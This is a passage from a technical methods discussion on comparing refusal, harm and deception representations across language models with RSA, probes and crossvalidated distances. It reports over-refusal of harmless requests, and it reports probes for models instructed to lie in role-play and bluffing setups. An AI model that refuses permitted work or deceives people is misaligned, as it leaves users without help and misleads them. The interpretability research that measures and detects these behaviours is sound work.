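| Contrast | What differs | Cosine with the usual direction |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful − answered harmless, new sample | harm and refusal | 0.92 |
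| Refused harmful − answered harmful | refusal only | 0.47 |
| Refused harmless − answered harmless | refusal only | 0.10 |

The directions from the last two contrasts have a cosine of only 0.28. They would be the same if refusal were a single component that the model adds to harmful and harmless requests alike. Sampling noise can't explain the difference, since repeated estimates of the noisier direction, the one for harmless requests, had a cosine of 0.77. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) also reports that mistaken refusals of harmless requests spread over more principal components than refusals of harmful ones.

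### Eleven refusal directions

Models also refuse for different reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* derives 11 refusal directions, each from 32 requests that call for a refusal and 32 harmless requests that the model answered. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between pairs of these directions ranges from −0.06 to 0.92.

| | Crime | Hate speech | Unsupported | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
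| General safety | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Crime | | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Hate speech | | | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Unsupported | | | | 0.63 |

"Unsupported" requests need an ability the model lacks, such as drawing a picture, and "incomplete" requests leave out necessary information. Directions for the same type built from different prompts had average cosines of 0.97 to 0.99, so the differences are not sampling noise.

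However, some of the pattern may come from the datasets. The general safety direction has cosines of only 0.13 to 0.31 with the four types that concern missing abilities or information, but a safety direction built from the same dataset as those types has cosines of 0.55 to 0.72 with them.

The types also differ in behaviour. The general safety direction accounts for most safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30–50% of requests of the four other types for reasons this direction does not capture.

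### The case for a single direction

The same paper also contains the best evidence for a simpler account, that all 11 directions produce the same refusal behavior and differ mainly in how the model words it. When steered at full strength with any one of them, Gemma refused at least 92% of the requests that called for a refusal and at least 93% of the harmless ones. The direction for unsupported requests made Gemma say it was unable to help, while the general safety direction made it cite safety or ethics.

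The agreement is partly a ceiling effect, because any directions that make a model refuse nearly everything will appear to have the same effect. At a lower strength, the four directions for missing abilities or information made Gemma refuse 38–40% of harmless requests, while the seven others made it refuse 56–82%. The directions trade correct refusals against mistaken ones in a similar way, but some cause more refusals than others at the same strength.

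Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many directions it takes to control refusal in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. For refusals of harmful requests, one direction was enough, and adding as many as four more made little difference. This supports the view that a single direction can control the refusals that matter most to safety. Different extraction methods produced different directions that worked about equally well, so there is more than one such direction.

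The account failed for refusals unrelated to safety. When a prompt told the models to refuse everything, including a question about nuclear fission, even five directions did not reliably control the refusals. In Llama they had too little effect, and in Qwen they made the answers incoherent. Part of the difference may come from the method, since Wang and colleagues derived the safety directions from pairs of requests and the general ones from pairs of responses. But the safety directions also had little effect on the general refusals, which fits the low cosines between safety refusals and other refusals.

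### One pooled condition or several sub-types

A researcher can average all the prompts for a concept into one condition or compare its sub-types separately. Pooling reduces noise because each condition has more prompts, but it can hide large differences. A pooled direction can resemble every sub-type even when the sub-types barely resemble one another. For example, the directions for general safety refusals and refusals of incomplete requests have a cosine of 0.13. If the two directions are equally long and the researcher pools equal numbers of prompts from each type, the pooled direction has a cosine of √((1 + 0.13)/2), or 0.75, with each of them.

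Pooling also leaves little for RSA to compare. With one condition each for deception, harm and refusal, a dissimilarity matrix has three distances. Three distances can fall in six orders, so two unrelated models would have the same order about one time in six. Splitting refusal into 11 types gives 55 distances between those types.

| Choice | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled condition | A broad probe carries over for this mixture of prompts. | Which sub-types carry over, or whether both models distinguish them alike. |
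| Separate sub-types | Which sub-types carry over, and whether their arrangement matches. | That one probe covers them all, or that untested sub-types carry over. |

Splitting a concept into sub-types helps only if the sub-types are distinct. Probe scores for the six kinds of deception correlated at 0.84 to 0.97, so giving each kind its own row would fill the matrix with near-copies of one row. One check is to build each sub-type's direction twice from separate prompts, and to merge two sub-types if their directions are as similar to each other as each is to its own repeat. The refusal types pass this check because repeats of the same type have a cosine similarity of at least 0.97, while different types reach at most 0.92.

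On current evidence, pooling refusals of harmful requests is defensible, as long as the claim doesn't extend to other refusals. Harm is a better candidate for splitting, because Zhao and colleagues found that harm directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do. Deception needs splitting most, at least into instructed and spontaneous cases.

Separating sub-types of deception also helps test how specific the shared concept is. A probe for omission transferred from model A to model B should detect omissions in B better than fabrications. If it detects both equally well, the models may share a representation of deception in general, but the result is not evidence that they share one specific to omission.

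## Ruling out wording, length and dataset as the source of agreement

Two models can represent the same prompts similarly because of the text itself, without sharing the concept. In the earlier four-prompt example, both refused prompts contain the words "my neighbour's" and neither answered prompt does, so a program that only counted shared words would also place the two refused prompts closest together.

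Word overlap gives a separate dissimilarity matrix, in which the distance between two prompts is 1 minus the fraction of their distinct words that appear in both. The lock and signature prompts share five of their nine distinct words, so their distance is 0.44. Pairs with equal distances get the average of their ranks.

| Pair | Word-overlap distance | Rank | Rank in A | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
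| lock, signature | 0.44 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| bread, tyre | 0.67 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| signature, bread | 0.67 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| lock, bread | 0.67 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| lock, tyre | 0.73 | 5.5 | 5 | 6 |
| signature, tyre | 0.73 | 5.5 | 6 | 4 |

Model A's distances have a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with word overlap, and model B's have a correlation of 0.77. The two models' distances correlate at 0.83 with each other, so A's distances match word overlap more closely than they match B's. Either a shared concept of refusal or a shared sensitivity to wording could explain the correlation between the models.

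### A refusal direction that followed grammar

An informal study posted to an online forum in 2026 found the same problem in real models. Its author recorded activations for 15 pairs of phrases such as "I can't" and "Of course", halfway through each model's layers, and averaged them over all tokens. The author then used the first principal component of the differences between paired phrases as the refusal direction. The nine models came from five families and ranged from DistilGPT-2, with 82 million parameters, to Llama 3.1 8B.

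The author scored 100 requests from a benchmark of harmful prompts along each model's direction, then tested how well each model's ranking matched the consensus of the other eight. The mean AUROC was 0.963. Base models, which rarely refuse anything, ranked the requests almost exactly as chat models did, so the ranking is unlikely to measure refusal.

The author then wrote 20 sets of four short texts, one for each combination of content (harmful or neutral) and grammatical register (command or statement). One set contained commands about creating ransomware and creating a screensaver, and a matching statement for each. The effect sizes below are partial eta squared, which is the variance due to a factor divided by the sum of that variance and the unexplained variance.

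| Direction built from | Agreement across models | Effect of register | Effect of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| refusing and complying phrases | AUROC 0.963 (nine models) | 0.638 | 0.083 |
| harmful and neutral commands | Spearman 0.891 (six models) | 0.613 | 0.006 |

The second direction was an attempt to fix the first. It came from the differences between harmful and neutral commands, so both commands in every pair had the same register. The models still agreed closely, and the direction still varied with register.

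This is possible because holding register constant while building a direction doesn't make the direction perpendicular to register. Suppose that changing a command into a statement moves the activations ten units along a register axis, and changing neutral content into harmful content moves them one unit along a harm axis. If a direction has a cosine of 0.98 with the harm axis and 0.2 with the register axis, the change in content shifts the score along that direction by 0.98 and the change in register shifts it by 2. Register then explains about four times as much variance as harm, even though the direction is almost parallel to the harm axis.

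The method may also have removed the harm signal. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average first, and the average of the 20 differences is what the harmful commands have in common. After that subtraction, the first component describes how the pairs differ from one another. Using a difference of means instead would have kept the average.

The design also favoured register in two other ways. First, a harmful command and its neutral twin differ by about one word, and averaging over all tokens dilutes that difference, whereas a command and a statement differ in most of their words. Second, register was mixed up with purpose. A statement contains no request to refuse, so even a good refusal direction might separate statements from commands. Neither direction was the standard difference of means. The study is therefore weak evidence about the standard refusal direction, but it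 is a clear example of high agreement on something other than the intended concept.

*Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that grammar matters. The study rewrote 100 harmful and 100 benign requests in eight grammatical forms. A harm probe trained only on commands was about 70% accurate on held-out requests in every form, so the models' representation of harm was fairly stable, but refusal varied with the form. In each of the 16 models tested, at least one other form was more likely than a command to get a harmful answer at least once in ten attempts. The largest such gap in each model ranged from 15 to 71 percentage points.

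Klerings and colleagues also found a feature in Gemma 2 2B that responds to commands. Strengthening it made the model refuse every harmful request it had previously answered that wasn't phrased as a command, while strengthening random features did so only 18% of the time. This link between commands and refusal probably comes from training data, since 59–87% of user prompts in three open datasets used to train chat models ended in a command. Two models trained on such data may both have learned to refuse partly based on grammar. They would then share a real refusal mechanism, but a probe for it might miss harmful requests in unusual forms.

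Steering with the 11 refusal directions showed that the standard kind of direction also affects how a model words its refusals. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found that adding a harmful-minus-neutral difference of means to prompts about the model itself raised safety-related words in Gemma 2 9B's refusals from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.16 for a random direction of the same size.

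### Deception probes and the length of the prompt

The second case concerns deception. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained a probe on lies in one small model and tested it in another. The models were Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2 1.7B. To make activations comparable across models, Nyoma described each activation by its cosine similarities to the activations of 48 neutral "anchor" prompts in the same model.

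In the four-prompt example, the lock and bread prompts can serve as anchors, so that each of the other two prompts is described by its cosines with them. In model A, the signature prompt has cosines of 0.90 with the lock prompt and 0.27 with the bread prompt, while the tyre prompt has 0.19 and 0.88. In model B, the cosines are 0.95 and −0.45 for the signature prompt and −0.32 and 0.89 for the tyre prompt. A probe that subtracts the bread cosine from the lock cosine gives the signature prompt a positive score and the tyre prompt a negative one in both models.

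Nyoma collected honest and false answers about 24 facts, standardised the 48 cosines within each model and trained a logistic regression on them. The mean AUROC over the six combinations of training and test model was 0.933, with a range of 0.87 to 0.98. However, the false answers came from role-play prompts, and the honest answers came from short direct questions. In a related experiment on capital cities, the lie prompts averaged 72.9 tokens and the honest ones 42.8. If lengths vary little around those averages, token count alone would separate lies from honest answers almost perfectly in any model.

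Nyoma ran two checks. The first added another way of eliciting lies, a bluffing game in which the model had to make the user believe something false. Probes trained on one format in one model still detected lies in the other format in another model, with a mean AUROC of 0.821. Of the 18 format-crossing tests, the paper reports 16 as significant in one place and 17 in another. Either number makes it unlikely that the role-play wording was the only cue. But both formats instruct the model to mislead, so the probes may detect that instruction rather than the lie.

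The second check padded the honest prompts with filler to match the length of the lie prompts. Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 remained strong, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer to and from Phi-3 dropped sharply or reversed. From Qwen to Phi-3, the AUROC fell from 0.96 to nearly 0.

An AUROC near 0 means the probe separated the two groups almost perfectly but scored the honest prompts as more deceptive than the lies. Phi-3 was unusually sensitive to the filler. With padding, its honest and lie prompts were 0.35 apart, compared with about 0.10 in the other models. The filler may therefore have caused the reversal, and Nyoma treats the Phi-3 result as unresolved.

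Padding also makes the successful pairs hard to interpret. It removes length as a cue but adds another, because only the honest prompts contain filler. A probe trained on padded prompts could therefore learn to detect filler rather than honesty.

Nyoma also tried to steer Qwen with a deception direction taken from Qwen itself. Adding the direction never produced a plausible false answer on eight test facts, and subtracting it never restored the truth. Steering had appeared to succeed on all eight under a looser criterion, which counted any answer without the correct word, but the outputs were incoherent and read like fiction, such as "Harmony" where the answer was Mercury. One would expect such outputs if the direction encodes the role-play. The direction failed even in the model it came from, so this result isn't evidence against steering transfer.

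### Crossing the concept with the wording

The best remedy is to write prompts in which the concept and the wording vary independently. In the earlier example, adding a harmless prompt such as "How do I water my neighbour's plants?" and a harmful one that doesn't mention a neighbour would show whether the models respond to the harmfulness of the request or to the mention of a neighbour.

With two contents and two registers there are four average activations: harmful commands (HC), neutral commands (NC), harmful statements (HS) and neutral statements (NS). The harm direction is then

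½[(HC − NC) + (HS − NS)].

If register shifts every activation by the same amount, the shift cancels within each pair of brackets. The direction can still respond to register, for the reason given above, so the AUROC should be calculated separately for commands and for statements. A stricter test is to train the probe on one register and test it on the other. In RSA, the equivalent is to correlate only the distances between prompts in the same register.

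*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes earlier research in which crossing worked. A truth direction learned only from affirmative statements mixes truth with grammatical polarity, and adding negated statements separates the two. The paper similarly recommends training truth probes on deceptive contexts as well as compliant ones, because in compliant contexts the true answer is always also the answer the prompt calls for.

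For deception, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) places true and false answers after the same prompt, which assigns the model a persona with false beliefs. Because the prompt is the same, its length and wording cannot distinguish the two groups. However, the experimenter supplies the answers, so the test may measure how the model represents a false sentence rather than its own decision to lie. Natarajan and colleagues instead varied the wording, using 34 pairs of system prompts that phrase the honest and dishonest instructions in different ways without naming a type of deception.

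Crossing removes only the factors a researcher has thought of, and each two-level factor doubles the number of versions of every item, so six factors need 64. Some factors also can't be fully separated from the concept. A harmful request and its harmless twin must differ by at least one word, and the harmful word is often rarer. The forum study suggests that rare, specialised words shifted the activations in its experiment too.

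### Matching lengths and testing the text alone

Selecting prompts of equal length is safer than padding the shorter ones. If padding is unavoidable, both groups should contain it. Models split text into tokens differently, so prompts of equal length in one model may differ in another, and the lengths need checking in each. Nyoma proposes using activations from the answer alone as another control. This removes differences in the number of tokens averaged, but the answer's activations still depend on the prompt before it. Matching length also doesn't remove differences in vocabulary.

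A classifier trained only on the text, without any model's activations, shows how much of a result the words could explain. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) trained one on the frequencies of words and word pairs. It reached AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreaking (tricking a model into breaking its rules). A transferred probe that scores 0.93 on such data may therefore be detecting only vocabulary. Tsatsos used four text-only baselines: single words, single words plus adjacent pairs, short character sequences, and the number of characters alone. The character-count baseline would be a useful addition to Nyoma's experiment.

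The text classifier may do as well as the probe even if the probe doesn't rely on wording, because the two may succeed for different reasons. Prompts with misleading vocabulary can help show whether the probe relies on wording. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes for detecting malicious requests on harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. The probes wrongly flagged 40–80% of these questions.

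### Regressing out the similarity of the texts

When it is too late to change the prompts, researchers can try to remove the effect of wording statistically. A partial correlation measures the agreement between two models that remains after accounting for a third matrix. For the four prompts and the word-overlap matrix, it is

(0.829 − 0.926 × 0.772) / √((1 − 0.926²)(1 − 0.772²)) = 0.48.

Word overlap therefore accounts for a good part of the original 0.83, although six pairs are far too few for a firm conclusion.

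*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to the matrices themselves. For each model, the method subtracts αK₀ from K, where K is the model's similarity or distance matrix, K₀ is the matching matrix for the raw inputs, and α is the number that makes the remainder as small as possible. This α equals the sum of the products of matching entries in K and K₀, divided by the sum of the squared entries of K₀. The method then compares the two models' remainders.

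In one demonstration with 20 images, the team scrambled the weights of two image networks with noise. The networks had a CKA of 0.99 in their first layer, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and a fine-tuned version of it. After the correction, the related pair scored higher, as one would expect, with 0.72 against 0.43 for the scrambled pair.

The correction assumes that the input's effect on the matrix is linear and additive. It works less well in deep layers, where a network has transformed its input many times. Cui and colleagues tested whether each score could tell 50 related pairs of networks from scrambled ones. In the first of eight blocks of layers, when the pairs were scrambled with noise, the correction raised the share that RSA identified from 18% to 100%. By the fourth block, neither version of RSA identified any, though corrected CKA still identified them all. From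 the fifth block on, no score identified more than 4%. Safety researchers usually take activations from middle or late layers, so a small change after this correction is weak evidence that wording doesn't matter.

The corrected correlation also depends on whether the regression includes a constant term. The formula has none, and applying it to the squared distances of the four prompts leaves their Spearman correlation at 0.83. Adding a constant lowers it to 0.60. A study that reports a corrected correlation should therefore describe exactly how it made the correction.

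Regression can also remove too much. Harmful prompts share words partly because they are harmful, so removing word overlap also removes some of the concept. In the example, "my neighbour's" occurs in exactly the prompts that both models refuse, so no calculation on these four prompts can separate the phrase from the refusal.

### Control matrices

A simpler precaution is to report how well each model agrees with control matrices that contain no information about the concept. One control can hold word-overlap distances, another differences in length, and a third a 0 for pairs in the same register and a 1 for the rest. If two models agree with each other hardly more than with such a control, their agreement is poor evidence for a shared concept. Each control misses some similarities. For example, word-overlap distances don't capture the relation between "steal" and "rob", so agreement about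 topic can remain after accounting for word overlap.

A broader control is an untrained model with the same architecture but random weights. Its activations still depend on which tokens a prompt contains, their order and their number, so comparing against it shows how much similarity arises without learning. This control doesn't rule out grammar or topic as the source of agreement, because models learn to represent those from data. Two trained models can therefore agree far more with each other than with an untrained one even if they share only a representation of grammar.

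A base model is a stricter control for refusal, because whatever it shares with chat models probably doesn't come from their safety training. This is why the near-identical rankings in the forum study were so informative. A base model is less useful as a control for harm. It can learn what is harmful from ordinary text, so its agreement with chat models is no reason to dismiss a result about harm.

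### Confounds that nobody has measured

All of these remedies require someone to identify the confound first. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) showed how misleading an unnoticed confound can be in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. They trained one image classifier on ordinary photographs in ten categories and another on the same photographs with a single added pixel, whose position indicated the category. The second network classified perfectly with the pixel and near chance without it, so the two networks relied on entirely different features.

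The team chose the pixel positions so that categories far apart in the first network also had pixels far apart in the image. On images with the pixel, the RSA score between the networks was close to the score between two normally trained networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated to the distances between categories in the first network.

The researchers got a similar result without copying any distances, which suggests that such a coincidence could also occur outside a contrived experiment. They used the 92 pictures from the study of monkeys and people described earlier. The pictures' categories form a hierarchy in which faces and bodies, for instance, are animate and tools are not. When the researchers placed the pixels according to this hierarchy, a network that relied on the pixels matched human brain data as well as a network trained on ordinary images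 did.

Safety prompts often have a similar hierarchy. Requests about hacking and fraud are both harmful, and they may also be closer to each other in vocabulary and phrasing than to requests for recipes. One model could represent the wording and another the intent, and their dissimilarity matrices might still match. Dujmović and colleagues know of no statistical method that fully removes confounds when they are unknown and present throughout the dataset.

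Changing the dataset can expose some of them. In a simpler demonstration, the same team compared one system that represents points by the distance between them with another that represents them by their angle from the origin. For clusters around (1, 8) and (8, 1), the two systems agreed closely, because the clusters are far apart and lie in different directions from the origin. For clusters around (1, 1) and (8, 8), which are far apart but lie in the same direction, agreement was low. A similarity score therefore depends on the prompt set as well as the models. The researchers recommend testing more varied datasets and designing stimuli for which the competing explanations predict different results.

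The design and analysis of an experiment can also create structure in the similarities. In *Representational structure or task structure?*, Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019) analysed brain scans from a task with 16 conditions, some of which often followed others. The blood-oxygen response to an event lasts more than 12 seconds, so responses to conditions that occur close together overlap, and separating them leaves correlated errors in the estimates. When the team put white noise through the same analysis, the resulting similarities explained 84% of the variance in those from the real scans. The bias also changed the order of the similarities, so using rank correlations wouldn't have removed it.

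Language models have no such delay, so prompts processed in separate conversations can't overlap in this way. But a shared system prompt, chat template or set of anchors could still add structure that has nothing to do with the concept. Running the whole analysis on an untrained model or meaningless text would reveal some of that structure. The bias Cai and colleagues describe arises in measurement, so better task design and analysis can reduce it, whereas a confound in the prompts remains even when every activation is exact.

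## Estimating distances that noise does not inflate

The average activation for a concept depends on which prompts a researcher uses. Another set, equally well controlled for wording and length, would give a slightly different average. These random errors make the measured distance between two averages too large instead of cancelling out.

### Why noisy averages look too far apart

Consider only one of the numbers in the activation, and suppose two concepts have the same true average. Suppose also that each estimated average is independently either 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal chance. The difference between the two estimates is then 0 half the time and otherwise 2 or −2. The difference averages 0, but its square averages 2, so the two concepts appear to differ.

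For whole activations, let μ₁ and μ₂ be the true averages and e₁ and e₂ the errors in their estimates. The squared distance between the estimates is

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + 2(μ₁ − μ₂)·(e₁ − e₂) + ‖e₁ − e₂‖².

The middle term averages zero because the errors do. The last term can't be negative, and if the two errors are independent, it averages the sum of their expected squared lengths. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of activations across prompts for one concept. Its trace, tr(Σ), is the sum of the variances of all the numbers in the activation. Averaging over m prompts divides this variance by m, so noise adds

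tr(Σ)(1/m₁ + 1/m₂)

to the squared distance, on average.

With 4,096 numbers per activation, a variance of 1 for each and 8 prompts per concept, noise adds 4,096 × (1/8 + 1/8) = 1,024 to the estimated squared distance on average. If the true squared distance is 100, the estimate averages 1,124, and more than 90% of it is noise. With 1,000 prompts per concept, noise adds only about 8.

### When the bias changes the order of the distances

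If noise adds the same amount to every squared distance, their order stays the same on average, so the bias has little effect on a rank correlation. The bias becomes a problem when the amounts differ, for example when a researcher has 1,000 prompts each for harm and refusal but only 8 for deception.

| Pair | True squared distance | Added by noise | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| deception, harm | 100 | 516 | 616 |
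| deception, refusal | 200 | 516 | 716 |
| harm, refusal | 300 | 8 | 308 |

Harm and refusal are actually the furthest apart, but they now look the closest. This can happen even with equal numbers of prompts. If the deception prompts are more varied than the others, their activations have a larger variance, which again inflates every distance to deception.

Correlated errors can also change the order of the distances. If the prompts for two concepts use the same scenarios, their averages tend to err in the same direction, so noise increases the distance between them less than it increases other distances. In *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020) simulated four conditions using pure noise, with a correlation of 0.15 between the errors of neighbouring conditions. They then compared how well the noise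 fitted two hypotheses. One grouped condition 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and the other grouped 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Neither was true, but the first fitted better in 76.8% of the simulations.

CKA is more vulnerable to noise than a correlation is, because even a constant bias in the distances affects it. Diedrichsen and colleagues show that CKA is equivalent to a cosine between two lists of ordinary, biased squared distances, corrected for the dependence among them. Unlike a correlation, this cosine does not subtract the average distance first. If noise makes up most of every distance in both models, CKA can therefore be close to 1 even when the true distances are unrelated.

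### Crossvalidated distances

A crossvalidated distance avoids the bias by never multiplying an error by itself. The simplest version has three steps.

1. Split the prompts for each concept into two halves at random.
2. In each half, subtract the second concept's average activation from the first's. This gives two differences, δ₁ and δ₂.
3. Take the inner product of δ₁ and δ₂.

Each difference is the true difference plus an error, so their inner product is the true squared distance plus two terms that each contain one error, plus the product of the two errors. These three error terms average zero if the errors in the two halves are independent, leaving the true squared distance.

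In the one-number example, suppose each half gives a difference of 0 with probability 1/2, and 2 or −2 with probability 1/4 each. The product of two independent differences is then 4 with probability 1/8, −4 with probability 1/8 and 0 otherwise, so it averages zero, as it should for identical concepts.

A negative estimate only means that the errors in the two halves happened to point in opposite directions. Estimates for identical concepts should average zero, so they must fall below zero about as often as above it. Replacing the negative values with zero would raise the average in the example to 0.5 and bring back the bias. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) uses the word "dissimilarity" because a mathematical distance can't be negative. Negative values work in a rank correlation but have no real square root, so researchers should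 leave the estimates in squared form.

With crossvalidated distances, each hypothesis in the pure-noise simulation won exactly half the time.

### Giving reliable directions more weight

The usual crossvalidated distance in neuroscience also takes account of noise being stronger in some directions than in others. It is called crossnobis, short for crossvalidated Mahalanobis distance. Before taking the inner product, the researcher multiplies the activations by Σ^(−1/2), which makes the noise equally strong in every direction. This step is known as whitening. If the researcher splits the prompts into M parts and averages over all pairs of different parts, the full formula is

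d = (1 / (M(M − 1))) Σₘ Σₙ≠ₘ δₘᵀ Σ⁻¹ δₙ,

where Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the noise covariance matrix and the other two sigmas are sums over parts.

Whitening can make a large difference for safety concepts. Suppose two concepts differ by 10 along a topic direction, where prompts for the same concept have a standard deviation of 10, and by 3 along a harm direction, where the standard deviation is 1. The ordinary squared distance is 100 + 9 = 109, of which harm contributes 8%. After whitening, the squared distance is 1 + 9 = 10, of which harm contributes 90%. A small but consistent concept is therefore less likely to disappear from the matrix the way the harm direction did in the earlier example with eleven directions. Whitening also meets the equal-noise condition of Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen's guarantee about linear probes.

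The difficulty is estimating Σ. For activations of 4,096 numbers it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and an estimate from fewer than 4,096 prompts has no inverse. Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam (2016), in *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances*, recommend shrinking the estimate towards its diagonal:

h × diagonal of Σ + (1 − h) × Σ.

An h of about 0.4 usually works well for fMRI, but there is no reason to expect the same value to suit language models. Schütt and colleagues prefer methods that estimate the amount of shrinkage from the data.

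*Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis* (2016) compared several dissimilarity measures on simulations and four fMRI datasets. Whitening made all of them more reliable, and crossnobis was preferable to both classification accuracy and correlation distance. Prompt variation may behave differently from scanner noise, so researchers should check that whitening also improves reliability in language models.

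### The price in variance

Crossvalidation removes the bias but makes each estimate more variable, because it discards the products of each part of the data with itself. According to the formulas of Diedrichsen and colleagues, splitting the data into M parts multiplies the variance that comes from noise times noise by M/(M − 1). This variance doubles with two parts and grows by a seventh with eight. The rest of the variance, which depends on the true distance, stays the same.

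For the earlier example, with a true squared distance of 100, 8 prompts per concept and normally distributed noise, the formulas give these results.

| Estimate | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary squared distance | 1,124 | 25 |
| Crossvalidated, two halves | 100 | 34 |
| Crossvalidated, eight single prompts | 100 | 26 |

Each separately processed prompt can form its own part of the data, so language model researchers can easily get most of the benefit. fMRI researchers have less freedom because only separate scanning runs are independent.

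The standard deviations in the table are too low because they were calculated as if the variance were spread equally over all 4,096 directions. If the same total variance lay in only 41 directions, the bias would not change, but noise alone would give the crossvalidated estimate a standard deviation of about 240. A single distance based on 8 prompts would then be nearly useless, and only more prompts could fix that.

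Crossvalidation isn't always the better choice. In simulations by Diedrichsen and colleagues with equal and independent noise, ordinary distances combined with a correlation identified the correct hypothesis more often than crossvalidated distances did, though the gap narrowed as the number of parts grew. When the errors of neighbouring conditions were correlated, ordinary distances were right 65.1% of the time, while crossvalidated distances did worse with two parts and better with more. Ordinary distances are defensible when every concept has equally many, equally varied and independent prompts, but few safety datasets meet all three requirements.

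### What counts as noise in a language model

A brain responds differently each time it sees the same picture, but a language model that processes the same prompt twice gives the same activation, apart from tiny rounding differences. The ordinary distance is therefore exact if each condition is a single prompt and the claim concerns only those prompts.

But a claim about deception covers more than the prompts in the dataset. Those prompts are a sample of the many that could express the concept, and a different sample would give a different average. This sampling causes the noise, so m in the formula is the number of prompts, and running the same prompts again doesn't reduce the noise.

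Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, measured how large this noise can be. They used pairs of messages about the same topic, one pleased and one annoyed, in English, Hausa or Yoruba. Each language had 25 topics with four pairs each. They chose a layer using ten topics, split the other fifteen into two groups, and computed a sentiment direction from each group. They repeated this for 100 random splits in each of four models and averaged the cosines between the two directions.

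| Language | Cosine between the two directions, range over four models |
|---|---|
| English | 0.74–0.87 |
| Hausa | 0.59–0.76 |
| Yoruba | 0.10–0.40 |

If the errors are independent, the cosine is roughly D/(D + N), where D is the true squared length of the direction and N is the amount noise adds to it in each group. For English, noise added about 15–36% to the squared length. At the lowest Yoruba cosine, it added about nine times the true squared length, even though each group contained around 30 pairs of messages.

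A probe can work despite this much noise. In the model with the lowest Yoruba cosine, a probe trained on the same layer still classified new messages with 62.5% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. A reproducible direction may also represent the wrong concept. When the team skipped their check for sentence length, one model's Yoruba directions had a cosine of 0.94 with each other but were almost parallel to a direction that separated long messages from short ones.

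### Errors that two models share

In neuroscience, noise usually makes two systems look less alike. The noise in one person's scan is unrelated to the noise in another's, so it adds different errors to their matrices and lowers the correlation between them. But when researchers record two regions of one brain during the same trials, the regions share spontaneous fluctuations that can make them look more alike than they are.

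Two language models that process the same prompts can share errors. If the deception prompts happen to mention money more often than examples of deception generally do, both models' average representations of deception shift towards money. Deception then appears too close to fraud and too far from flattery in both models, which raises the correlation between their distance matrices.

The effect can be large when one concept has more varied prompts than the others. Suppose two models have unrelated representations of four concepts, and the prompts for one concept are so varied that noise dominates its distances. The three pairs that include this concept then have the three largest distances in both models. Even if the distances are otherwise randomly ordered, the Spearman correlation between the two models' distances averages 0.77. With 11 concepts, one such concept still produces an average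 correlation of 0.45.

Even equally varied prompts can produce misleading agreement between models. Suppose a researcher randomly divides 80 recipe prompts into ten groups and treats each group as a concept. The groups differ only by chance, so they don't correspond to real concepts. But if both models represent individual recipes similarly, both will place groups with many desserts near each other, and their distance matrices will match. This match is real, but it comes from the particular recipes in the sample rather than from shared concepts.

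Giving the two models different prompts for the same concepts makes the chance errors in one matrix unrelated to those in the other. The bias from unequal variety remains, since the more varied concept is likely to be more varied in both sets of prompts. Crossvalidation removes that bias but not the chance errors that the models share when given the same prompts, so a study of concept averages needs both methods.

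| Distances | Prompts | What can still create false agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | same for both models | unequal bias and shared chance errors |
| ordinary | different for each model | unequal bias |
| crossvalidated | same for both models | shared chance errors |
| crossvalidated | different for each model | neither of these |

When the two models process separate prompts, each matrix is estimated from only half of the data. Noise then weakens the agreement between the matrices, as it does in comparisons between brains, and their reliability limits how high their correlation can be. The researcher can recover some of the lost precision by swapping the prompt sets and averaging the two correlations. Separate prompts aren't an option when each condition is a single prompt, because both models must then process the same text.

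A random split can put related prompts in different sets, so related prompts need to be kept together. Said and colleagues kept all four pairs on a topic in the same group, because sharing topics between groups would have inflated the agreement between those groups. Prompts from the same template or the same writer also need to be kept together.

In *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment*, Tan and Deng (2026) describe an error that crossvalidation can't remove. They analysed EEG recordings from people who viewed street scenes in two blocks. Each block contained the same scenes for everyone, so anything that changed between the blocks made scenes from different blocks look less alike in every participant and every part of the data. A matrix that recorded only which block each scene belonged to correlated at 0.22 with the crossvalidated brain distances. After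 the researchers subtracted each block's average response, the correlation fell to −0.01. The same problem arises if every deception prompt in a safety dataset uses one template and every harm prompt uses another, and separate prompt sets won't help.

### When all activations point nearly the same way

Many studies use cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine between two activations. In some models, all activations share a large component and so point in nearly the same direction, a property called anisotropy. Suppose every activation of model A in the four-prompt example had a fourth number equal to 100. The cosine between the lock and signature prompts would rise from 0.90 to 0.99975, and the cosine between the lock and tyre prompts from 0.19 to 0.998.

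In exact arithmetic, this does little harm, because the cosine distances are tiny but fall in the same order as the straight-line distances. In practice, small errors can distort them. A 16-bit number just below 1 can change only in steps of about 0.0005, which is larger than the cosine distance of 0.00025 between the lock and signature prompts.

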